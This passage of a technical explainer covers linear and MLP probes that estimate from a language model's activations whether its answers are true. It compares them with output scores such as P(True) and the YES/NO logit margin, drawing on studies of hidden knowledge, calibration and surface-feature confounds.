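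$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \right]$$

The Darwin text contributes −log 0.80, or 0.22, and the Wallace text −log 0.70, or 0.36. If someone had labeled the Darwin text false, it would contribute 1.62. Training lowers the total by adjusting the weights in small steps. For a single text, the step is proportional to $(y - p)\,h$. With $y = 1$ and $p = 0.80$, a step of size 1 adds 0.20 times the activation to $w$ and 0.20 to $b$. This gives $w = (1.38, -0.88, 0.62)$ and $b = -0.10$, and the output for the Darwin text rises to 0.87.

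### What the loss makes the output mean

Many losses would train a probe to separate true texts from false ones. Cross-entropy also makes the output an estimate of a probability. Suppose that a share $q$ of the texts with a certain activation are true. The probe has to give them all the same output $p$, and their average loss is $-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$. Its derivative,

$$\frac{p - q}{p(1-p)},$$

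is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above it, so the loss is lowest at $p = q$, as it is for the Brier score. A loss with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. If $q$ is 0.7, the average loss is 0.61 for an output of 0.7, 0.76 for 0.9 and 1.39 for 0.99.

Training the probe to minimize the average distance between output and label would give a different result. If a fraction $q$ of a group of texts is true and the probe outputs $p$ for each, the expected distance is $q(1-p) + (1-q)p$. For $q = 0.7$, this equals $0.7 - 0.4p$, which is lowest at $p = 1$, so the probe would output 1 for every text in the group even though 30% of them are false.

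Training a probe to minimize cross-entropy gives an estimate of how often texts with a given activation are true, among texts collected in the same way as the training data. The estimate can be poor, for example because a linear probe can only produce probabilities of the form $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. At the minimum, the probe's average output on the training data equals the share of true texts in it, but the outputs may still be too high for one kind of text and too low for another.

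Having too few labels is a bigger problem. With 4,096 numbers in each activation and only 1,000 texts, some choice of $w$ will almost always separate the true texts from the false ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. Doubling all the weights then lowers the loss further and pushes the outputs closer to 0 and 1. Researchers usually prevent this by adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

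Wang uses this penalty and also weights the texts so that true and false answers count equally in total. Qwen3-8B, one of the models he tested, answered 69.9% of the questions about filings correctly. Balanced weights fit the probe as if this share were 50%, so an answer with a 70% chance of being right gets an output of only about 0.50. This hardly affects how answers are ranked, but anyone who wants a credence has to convert the output back.

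### Adding hidden layers

Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network in place of logistic regression. It passes the activation through three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units:

$$a_1 = \text{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1), \quad a_2 = \text{ReLU}(W_2 a_1 + b_2), \quad a_3 = \text{ReLU}(W_3 a_2 + b_3), \quad p = \sigma(w \cdot a_3 + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, which lets the network learn curved boundaries between true and false texts. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the network has about 1.09 million parameters, while logistic regression has 4,097.

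They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning facts about one topic, such as cities. Half of the sentences were true. In these 2023 experiments, average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B, both open models from Meta. A network with a million parameters might memorize its training sentences, so they also trained one on randomly shuffled labels. That network reached 62.5% accuracy on its training data, compared with 86.4% for the network trained on the real labels, which suggests that memorization played a limited role.

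The extra layers may not be necessary. Haller and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B, and both had an AUROC of at least 0.96. However, *LUMOS* (2026) still uses the original design, applying it to multiple-choice questions. It attaches each of the four options to the question in turn and chooses the option with the highest classifier output.

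### The difference between two averages

Marks and Tegmark proposed a linear probe that requires no optimization. They average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p = \sigma(\theta \cdot h)$$

Here $h$ is the activation minus the mean activation over the whole dataset. They chose this design because logistic regression can classify well and still find a different direction from the one in which the network represents truth.

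An example with two numbers per activation shows how. Suppose a statement's truth adds (1, 0) to its activation and its falsehood subtracts (1, 0). An unrelated feature, such as whether the statement is about Europe, adds or subtracts (3, 3). There are four possible activations:

| | About Europe | Not about Europe |
|---|---|---|
| True | (4, 3) | (−2, −3) |
| False | (2, 3) | (−4, −3) |

The average activation is (1, 0) for the true statements and (−1, 0) for the false ones, so the difference of means is (2, 0), the direction of truth. Logistic regression instead finds a multiple of (1, −1), because the first number minus the second is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. That direction classifies all four statements correctly, while (2, 0) gets two of them wrong. But adding (2, 0) to the activation of the false statement about Europe gives (4, 3), the activation of the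 true one. Adding (1, −1) gives (3, 2), which changes the Europe feature as well.

To classify texts from the same source as the training data, Marks and Tegmark use a corrected formula, $p = \sigma(\theta \cdot \Sigma^{-1} h)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within the true and false groups. In the example, once a little noise is added so that $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the correction turns (2, 0) into nearly a multiple of (1, −1). If both groups are the same size and normally distributed with the same covariance, the corrected output is exactly the probability that the statement is true. The uncorrected output has no such justification, and it would be 0.98 for the false statement about Europe.

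They then tested whether the network uses these directions. Their prompts contained two labeled statements about the meaning of Spanish words, a third statement, and the words "This statement is:". When the third statement was false, they added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of it, scaled so that the probe would score the average false statement like the average true one. When it was true, they subtracted the direction. They recorded how much the difference between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" changed, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treated false statements like real true ones, or the reverse. The probes in this table learned from statements about the locations of cities, including negated ones:

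| Model and change | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, true to false | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, false to true | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, true to false | 0.95 | 1.00 |

In these 2023 results, the difference of means had much larger effects in the smaller model, although both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A large effect means that changing activations along this direction changes the model's verdict, but the direction may not represent truth. Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference of means from nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. This direction classified statements poorly but had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model. They suggest this may be because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be probable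 text.

### Training without truth labels

Labels are costly, and on hard questions people may get them wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method that does without them, called *contrast-consistent search* or CCS. It writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two texts must be true and the other false. A linear probe gives them the outputs $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimizes the average over all questions of

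$$\left[ p^+ - (1 - p^-) \right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes pairs of outputs that don't sum to 1. Outputs of 0.5 for every text would make this term 0, so the second term penalizes them. Before training, one subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could reach a loss of 0 by detecting which word comes last. The trained probe's credence in "yes" is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, so outputs of $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$ give a credence of 0.85.

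The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same loss, 0.01, as outputs of 0.1 and 0.9. For simplicity, Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and reported the more accurate one. Accuracy averaged 71.2% over five models. Choosing the answer to which the model gave the higher probability, after correcting for a general bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%. Logistic regression trained with labels gave 83.7%.

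CCS is better suited to sorting answers than to producing credences. When the two outputs sum to 1, the loss is the square of the smaller one, which is lowest when the outputs are 0 and 1. Outputs closer to 0 and 1 therefore reduce the loss even when the activations only support a credence of 0.7.

The method may also find something other than truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that a probe for an arbitrary feature can have as low a loss as a probe for truth. For example, a probe has a loss of 0 if it outputs 1 for the first text and 0 for the second when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. A linear probe can only do this if the activations represent the feature in the right way. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between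 the two texts, but the next most prominent difference may not be truth.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoided truth labels by predicting whether a model's answers to a question would disagree. For each training question, they generated one answer and saved an activation from it, then sampled ten more answers and calculated their semantic entropy $H$. They divided the questions into a low and a high group at the threshold that minimizes

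$$\sum_{\text{low}} (H - \bar{H}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{\text{high}} (H - \bar{H}_{\text{high}})^2$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of a group. For entropies of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 1.4 and 1.6, the threshold would fall between 0.3 and 1.4. Logistic regression then predicts from the activation which group a question is in. A new question requires no extra samples, whereas computing semantic entropy directly makes answering 5 to 10 times as expensive.

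Kossen and colleagues argue that entropy should be easier to extract than truth because entropy is a property of the model, while truth depends on the world outside it. In their experiments, probes trained on entropy also carried over to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness. But an output of 0.2 from an entropy probe means that the answers to this question have a 20% chance of high entropy. Turning that into a credence that an answer is true takes some labeled answers, though probably far fewer than are needed to train a probe with thousands of weights. Like semantic entropy itself, the output isn't suited to ranking two answers to the same question.

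### Choosing the token and the layer

The last token is the usual choice, but its activation may not preserve what a probe needs. Orgad and colleagues looked for a better place in replies such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". The *exact answer tokens* are the ones whose replacement would make the reply right or wrong, here "Hartford". They trained linear probes at several positions, chose the best layer for each, and measured AUROC on trivia questions and math problems:

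| Activation from | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, math | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The probe at the exact answer did best throughout, although for Llama 3 on trivia the gain over the last token was only 0.02. Locating the exact answer requires an extra step, for which Orgad and colleagues used another language model. The probe at the end of the question runs before the model has written anything, so it gives every answer to that question the same credence. Its AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77 can only come from predicting which questions the model tends to get right.

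Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment to choose which token's activations to use. They ran a model on a false statement about Chicago and a true one about Toronto, copied individual activations from the second run into the first, and checked which ones moved the verdict toward "TRUE". Apart from the city name and the end of the prompt, the influential activations were over the last word of the statement and the punctuation after it. Marks and Tegmark used the punctuation mark because activations over the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself. For example, all statements ending in "China" were close together, whether true or false.

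*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to reading activations at any fixed position, because information about truth might be lost before the full stop. It also reports that existing probes confidently label statements that are neither true nor false. A single output between 0 and 1 is ambiguous here, because 0.5 could mean that half of such texts are true or that the text makes no claim. Training the probe with a third class can separate the two cases. *Does It Know?* similarly extends CCS with a class for uncertain texts.

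The answers Wang studied contained up to 400 tokens of written calculation, and he averaged the activations over all of them. For a linear probe, this is the same as averaging the scores $w \cdot h_t + b$ of the individual tokens $t$ before applying $\sigma$. A single token with a very low score therefore has little effect in a long answer, much as one improbable word barely changes a length-normalized probability. Averaging worked better than using the last token of the prompt. The comparison didn't include exact answer tokens, so it doesn't establish whether they work better than averaging for long calculations.

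He fixed the layer in advance at two thirds of the network's depth and then checked the others. AUROC rose from 0.67–0.70 at the embeddings to 0.76–0.79 at around two thirds, and stayed about level after that. For Llama-3.1-8B the best layer was near the middle, but using it would have raised AUROC only from 0.765 to 0.778.

Some of this performance does not come from what the network has learned. In a pilot with 800 questions, Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and it still reached an AUROC of 0.625. That probe could only have used surface features of the text, such as which words appear in it. For probes on these questions, about 0.63 is therefore a better baseline than 0.5.

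### Whose texts, and which questions

A model computes the same activations for a text whether it generated the text or is reading it from a file, as long as the preceding text is the same. The source of the training texts still matters because it determines which kinds of error the probe learns from. A model's own errors are usually more plausible than those a dataset may contain, such as "The atomic number of hydrogen is 34", which few models would generate.

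Azaria and Mitchell saw the effect when they applied their probes to 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b. At layer 20, previously the best layer, accuracy fell from 71% to 60%. The probes classified about 70% of the sentences as true, while human judges rated only 48.6% true. Raising the threshold for "true" from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy at layer 28 from 64% to 71%. The test of the new threshold used only about 170 sentences, so its standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. Even so, an output of 0.8 clearly corresponded to a different probability of truth for these sentences than for the dataset.

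Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the generated sentences were also less clearly true or false. For example, the judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter. If the probe is meant to check a model's answers, the safest training data is a sample of that model's answers to similar questions.

One also has to decide whether to include questions that the model can't answer. Marks and Tegmark used only statements whose truth their models were very likely to recognize, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". This suited their study of how networks represent truth, but it is a problem for someone who wants credences. Almost every training text is a clear case, so the probe has few examples of activations when the model has little information. An output of 0.9 for an obscure claim would then be an extrapolation.

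Training on all of a model's answers fills this gap, but the false answers will mostly belong to hard questions, so the probe may learn to detect hard questions instead of false answers. The results from probing at the end of the question suggest that detecting hard questions would be enough for a fairly good AUROC. Including several answers to each question, some true and some false, should help, because question difficulty is then the same for both.

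Researchers also have to decide how to treat refusals. Orgad and colleagues leave them out because they are easy to classify as incorrect, while Wang counts them as wrong answers. For Qwen3-8B, Wang's probe separated refusals from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.98, so including many refusals can make a probe look better at detecting false claims than it is.

### One number for many claims

A probe's credence is about whatever its labels record. Wang's labels record whether the final number is right, so his probe's credence is about that number, even though the probe averages activations from the whole calculation. Orgad and colleagues label a reply by its answer to the question, so a reply that correctly names Hartford and then gives the wrong population is still labeled 1.

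A biography or a medical summary has no single answer. Suppose it makes ten claims and each has a credence of 0.95. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. Someone who reads 0.95 as the credence for the whole text will greatly underestimate the risk of an error somewhere in it. A single number is therefore only useful together with the rule that produced it:

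| What the number is about | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All ten claims are true, if they are independent | Product | 0.60 |
| All ten claims are true, whatever their dependence | Lower and upper bounds | 0.50 to 0.95 |
| The expected share of true claims | Average | 0.95 |

The bounds correspond to two extreme cases. If all ten claims depend on having identified the right person, they may be true or false together, in which case the chance that all are true is 0.95. If an error in one claim rules out errors in the others, each claim is wrong in a separate 5% of cases, and the chance that all are true is 0.50. The average is valid in both cases because expected values add up regardless of dependence.

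Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that when a system works through a task in many steps, each step builds on the earlier ones, so errors are correlated. Calibrated probabilities for the steps therefore needn't give a calibrated probability for the whole task. The same applies to a long text whose later claims rely on earlier ones. One could train the probe on labels for whole texts, but if one error makes a text false, nearly all long texts will get the same label.

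Getting a separate credence for each claim is also difficult, because the activation at the end of the fifth sentence reflects the first four sentences as well, and some of them may be false. Azaria and Mitchell suggest training the probe on the difference between the activation at the end of each statement and the activation at the end of the previous one. Another option is to run each claim through the model by itself, but this requires another pass for every claim, and someone first has to replace words like "she" and "there" with what they refer to.

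### Cost and access

Using a trained linear probe takes almost no extra computation. The model already computes the activations while it generates the answer, so if the program keeps them, the probe adds only one inner product per answer. In Wang's experiments this meant multiplying and adding 3,584 or 4,096 pairs of numbers. Generating a single token with an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 8 billion such operations, about two million times as many. Averaging over tokens takes little memory, since the program only has to keep a running sum. If the program didn't save the activations, it has to run the question and answer through the model again, which takes about as much computation as P(True).

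Reading the activations requires a copy of the weights, which is the main restriction. Each probe is also fitted to one layer of one network. Further training changes the activations, so after an update someone has to recheck the probe on labeled answers and may have to refit it.

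## Whether activations separate true from false answers better than outputs do

P(True) and the logit margin require neither labeled answers nor the network's weights, so a probe is worth training only if it ranks answers better than they do. In principle, activations can't do worse than outputs, because the network computes its logits from the last activation, and anyone who has that activation can calculate any score based on the logits. But real probes are usually linear, use only one layer and learn from a few thousand labels, so they may miss much of what the activations contain. In experiments, their advantage in AUROC over output scores has ranged from none to 0.45, depending on the task.

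### Ranking the answers to one question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure what a model knows about a fact by how well a score ranks the possible answers to a question about it. Let $A$ be the set of correct answers to a question $q$, in all their phrasings, and $B$ the set of plausible but incorrect ones, such as other people's names if the question asks for a person. For a score $S$,

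$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\right]$$

$K$ is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. A second measure, perfect knowledge, is whether $K$ is exactly 1, meaning that every correct answer outranks every incorrect one.

One of their questions is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows four scores from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, for each of six answers.

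| Answer | Correct? | Sequence probability | Length-normalized | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
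| ***K*** | | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |

The two correct and four incorrect answers form eight correct-incorrect pairs. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight, and P(True) does so in five. P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, which $K$ counts as a failure and AUROC would count as half a success. The probe's scores would still be poor estimates of the probability that an answer is correct, because accepting only answers that score above 0.5 would reject all six, including both correct ones.

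In this terminology, a model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some score computed from its activations has a higher average $K$ than every score computed from its token probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

$K$ compares answers to the same question, while AUROC is usually calculated over the answers to many questions at once, so the two can differ a lot. A probe at the end of the question, like those of Orgad and colleagues, can have an AUROC above 0.7, but its $K$ is 0 because it gives every answer to a question the same score. $K$ can also be higher than AUROC. Suppose the true and false answers to one question score 3 and 2, and those to another score 1 and 0. $K$ is 1 for both questions, but the AUROC over all four answers is 0.75 because the false answer to the first question outranks the true answer to the second.

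### Three models and 1,700 questions

Gekhman and colleagues compared the scores on post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used about 1,700 questions of four types: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. Each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, they generated one answer by *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next token, and sampled 1,000 more at a temperature of 1. They added the reference answer if it wasn't among these, which happened for 64% of the questions.

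Another language model labeled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference. This was necessary because simple string matching would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question. The researchers checked 1,080 of the model's labels by hand and estimated that more than 99% of all its labels were right.

The probe was a logistic regression trained on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding. The training data paired each correct answer with an incorrect answer to the same question, sampled at a temperature of 2. This pairing kept the probe from just learning to detect hard questions. The best layer was chosen using about 200 separate questions.

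The probe had a higher average $K$ than sequence probability, length-normalized probability and P(True) for all three models and all four types of question. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score, with a 57% advantage for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. All twelve differences were statistically significant. P(True) was always the best output score, so even without a probe, the models' judgments of finished answers separated true from false ones better than their probabilities of generating those answers did.

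A relative gap can look larger than it is. If P(True) had a $K$ of 0.50, a 14% gap would put the probe at 0.57, and a 57% gap would put it at 0.785. If P(True) had a $K$ of 0.80, a 57% gap would be impossible, because $K$ can't exceed 1. Large relative gaps therefore occur only where the best output score ranks answers fairly badly.

### Correct answers that never came up

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet on 9% of all questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every incorrect answer even though the model had never generated it. This share fell to 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues counted only cases where no correct answer in any phrasing had been sampled and the reference answer had a sequence probability below 0.01.

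The chance that an answer with probability $p$ never appears in 1,000 samples is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This is about 0.00004 for $p = 0.01$, 0.05 for $p = 0.003$, and 0.37 for $p = 0.001$. So an answer that never appears likely has a probability below about 0.003, but the model might still produce it in a much larger sample.

They then used the scores to choose one answer per question from the 1,000 samples. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct.

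| Chosen answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| A random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| The most common answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest sequence probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
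| A correct answer whenever there is one | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Choosing answers with the probe raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over greedy decoding, but by only 1.4 points over choosing them by sequence probability. Adding the reference answer to the candidates would have raised accuracy by another 8.3 points, mostly on questions where the probe would have picked the right answer if the model had generated it.

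In the last row, at least one sampled answer was correct for 44.3% of questions, but the probe picked a correct one for only 23.7%. For the remaining 20.6%, it scored a wrong answer above a correct one that the model had generated. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these correct answers were lucky guesses. With 1,000 attempts, a model can name the right record label without any information about the musician.

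Gemma had the largest gap in $K$, yet choosing by probe improved on sequence probability by just 0.5 points. Part of the reason is that $K$ averages over all pairs, while the choice depends only on which answer scores highest. If there are one correct answer and 100 incorrect ones, and five of the incorrect ones score higher than the correct one, $K$ is 0.95 but the chosen answer is wrong. The table also leaves out P(True), which had the highest $K$ of the output scores. Choosing by P(True) might have worked better than choosing by sequence probability, so the probe's advantage over output scores in choosing answers could be smaller than 1.4 points.

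### A trained probe against untrained scores

The probe was trained on 4,000 labeled answers to questions of the same four types. The output scores used no labeled answers, and P(True) came from a single prompt with no worked examples, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the labels.

Using labels to calibrate P(True) or fit a new threshold wouldn't have changed $K$, because the answers would stay in the same order. Combining the three output scores with learned weights or adding worked examples to the prompt could have changed the order, but Gekhman and colleagues tried neither. They did prompt the models for confidence ratings on several numerical scales, which worked much worse than P(True).

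The probe may also have learned from its training questions which answers are often right, since the same companies and record labels recur from one question to the next. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the probe also did better on questions about spouses, where the same name rarely answers two questions. A classifier trained only on the text of the answers would have tested this directly.

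Taken literally, the definition of hidden knowledge would normally count any linear probe of the final layer as a score computed from token probabilities. Like the margin between YES and NO, the difference between any two logits can be computed from token probabilities and is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation. A vocabulary typically has over 30,000 tokens, while an activation has about 4,000 numbers, so a weighted sum of these differences can normally reproduce any linear probe of that layer. Hidden knowledge would then exist only if some earlier layer ranked answers better than every such combination. In practice, the claim is that the probe outperforms three commonly used scores, and it depends on how good those three are.

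### A model that always says yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much of what looks like hidden knowledge is already in the logits. They gave language models premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion follows, YES or NO. The 600 valid conclusions came from 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. They had a language model create 600 invalid ones by changing a single detail in each, most often by adding or removing a "not".

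Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe at layer 18 had an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures it wasn't trained on. But the logit margin between YES and NO, which requires no training, had an AUROC of 0.887.

The margins were higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but all were positive. They averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point at which the answer switches from YES to NO. For example, if a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.2 and an invalid one 2.5, the probabilities of YES are 0.96 and 0.92, so the model accepts both. Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold of 2.93, which separates the two. Moving the threshold from 0 to 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on logical structures that hadn't been used to fit it.

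Larger models in the same family had less to repair:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. The margin avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the model writes next. For the 8B model, the probe's advantage over the margin was less than 0.01.

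The threshold also explained much of the models' sensitivity to prompts. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The margin's AUROC varied much less. Giving the 0.6B model four worked examples brought its average margin to almost exactly zero and raised accuracy to about 81%, the same as with the fitted threshold, while the margin's AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893.

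The probe's AUROC of 0.964 only partly reflects whether conclusions follow from their premises. When Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on the conclusions alone, it still reached 0.817, because many invalid conclusions are implausible sentences. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion used the same words with their roles swapped, where the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

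They therefore added a task in which the candidate answer alone doesn't reveal whether it is true. An ant moves around a grid according to a list of instructions, and the candidate answer states where it ends up. Each false answer is the true endpoint of another route, so true and false answers have the same distribution, and a probe given only the answer scored exactly 0.500. For routes of two or three moves, the AUROC was 0.587 for the 0.6B model's margin and 0.704 for the probe on its activations. For routes of four to six moves, the figures were 0.538 and 0.581, apparently because the model had computed little about the endpoint that a probe could detect.

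### When the text gives the error away

Truth judgments are easier to study on supplied answers than on text that a model writes freely. Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusions themselves, and compared probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the text, including its length, format and completeness. For the 4B model, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 under strict labels and 0.970 under lenient ones, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probes. Combining the features with the activations did not improve performance.

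The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so one could often recognize an error from the text's length or format. A high AUROC for a probe doesn't establish here that the activations represent truth, because the activations also encode these features.

How researchers label answers can make this worse. When answers were labeled correct if they matched keywords in the reference conclusion, probes scored 0.856 and the visible features scored slightly higher, at 0.870. When two language models judged the answers by a strict standard, the share labeled correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. Many of the answers originally labeled correct merely contained the right words, and a probe can learn to detect that kind of text.

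### How far the two studies conflict

Villuri and colleagues present their result as a correction to earlier claims about hidden knowledge, and it does correct one kind of claim. If a model answers wrongly but the right answer can be recovered from its activations with a probe, the cause may be a badly placed threshold, which anyone with access to the token probabilities can adjust.

A threshold error can't explain the gap in $K$, however. Suppose the margin for an answer $a$ to question $q$ is

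$$m(q,a) = s(q,a) + c(q)$$

where $s$ is informative and $c$ is a tendency to say yes that may differ between questions. In a comparison of two answers to the same question, $c(q)$ cancels out. The model could say YES to every answer and still have a $K$ of 1.

Gekhman and colleagues had already included the margin in their comparison. They calculated P(True) from the logits of only two answer tokens, so it ranks answers exactly as the margin does. The probe beat P(True) too. It did about equally well when they trained it on activations from the P(True) prompt, which asks whether the answer is correct, so its advantage doesn't come from a difference in input text.

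That prompt may have lowered P(True)'s score by making the model reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters can badly confuse a model. With "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one order of the options, meaning it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but backwards. P(True) clearly wasn't reversed in the earlier study, since it was the best output score, but it is unknown whether words like YES and NO would have given it a higher $K$.

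The tasks differ as well. In the logic task, everything the model needs is in the prompt, and by 4B the margin has almost no room for improvement. The questions about spouses and record labels require obscure facts that the models recall poorly. The model also only partly manages the short ant routes, and there too the probe gained more than at 4B or 8B in the logic task. Both results could well be right if the probe's advantage shrinks as a model gets better at the task.

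Surface features are also less of a worry for $K$. The answers were short names, so few could be fragments, and every comparison was between answers to the same question. But some names are more famous than others, and a probe may detect this.

### Common misconceptions and ordinary questions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared scores from activations with scores from outputs on several sets of questions, including TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions and come with correct and incorrect answers. The team ran these supplied answers through 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters and recorded the activation at the last token.

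They scored an answer by its distance to two points: the average activation of the correct answers and the average activation of the incorrect ones. Before measuring the distances $d_c$ and $d_i$, they reduced the activations to a few directions that vary most with the labels. The score is

$$\frac{e^{-d_c}}{e^{-d_c} + e^{-d_i}} = \sigma(d_i - d_c)$$

An answer whose distance is 2 from the average for correct answers and 3 from the average for incorrect ones scores 0.73. This simple rule ranked answers about as well as logistic regression. The table shows AUROCs for Qwen2-7B, using the same P(True) prompt for all four datasets.

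| Questions | P(True) | Distance score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.477 | 0.929 | +0.452 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.952 | 0.967 | +0.015 |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 0.931 | 0.963 | +0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 | −0.011 |

Cho and colleagues attribute the difference on TruthfulQA to how its questions were chosen. A model that has learned a misconception will give the wrong answer a high P(True). The size of the gap depends on the set-up, but it was still large in another of their TruthfulQA comparisons, where a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.94 and P(True) from the same model had 0.64.

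It is less clear whether the probe detects truth or style. People wrote the answers in TruthfulQA, and true answers to questions about myths may differ in style from false ones, for instance by denying that anything unusual happens. Length alone gave an AUROC of just 0.54. To rule out other effects of style, Cho and colleagues tested the probe on paraphrased answers to new questions, where it reached 0.926. But the paraphrases only added phrases such as "Simply put" before the original answers. They also didn't test whether a classifier trained on the answers' text could separate true from false.

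Even for GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 on TruthfulQA. Such a small model seems unlikely to have learned enough to refute popular myths, so differences in wording between true and false answers probably account for part of the score. The larger models' scores of 0.91 to 0.97 may reflect more knowledge, but measuring how much would require a baseline that uses only the text.

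Results on supplied answers may also overstate how well a probe works on a model's own answers. On CommonsenseQA, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.957 for supplied answers but only 0.688 for the answers that Qwen2-7B chose itself. Some decline is expected because a model mostly chooses answers it rates highly. This excludes the false answers it rejects, which are the easy cases for a probe.

### Confident errors about company filings

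Wang used the models' own answers. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, which require calculations from excerpts of company filings. Besides P(True), he computed three scores from the token log probabilities: the average over the whole response, and the average and minimum over the final answer. He then trained classifiers to combine all four scores, using the same labels as the probe, and reported the classifier that did best.

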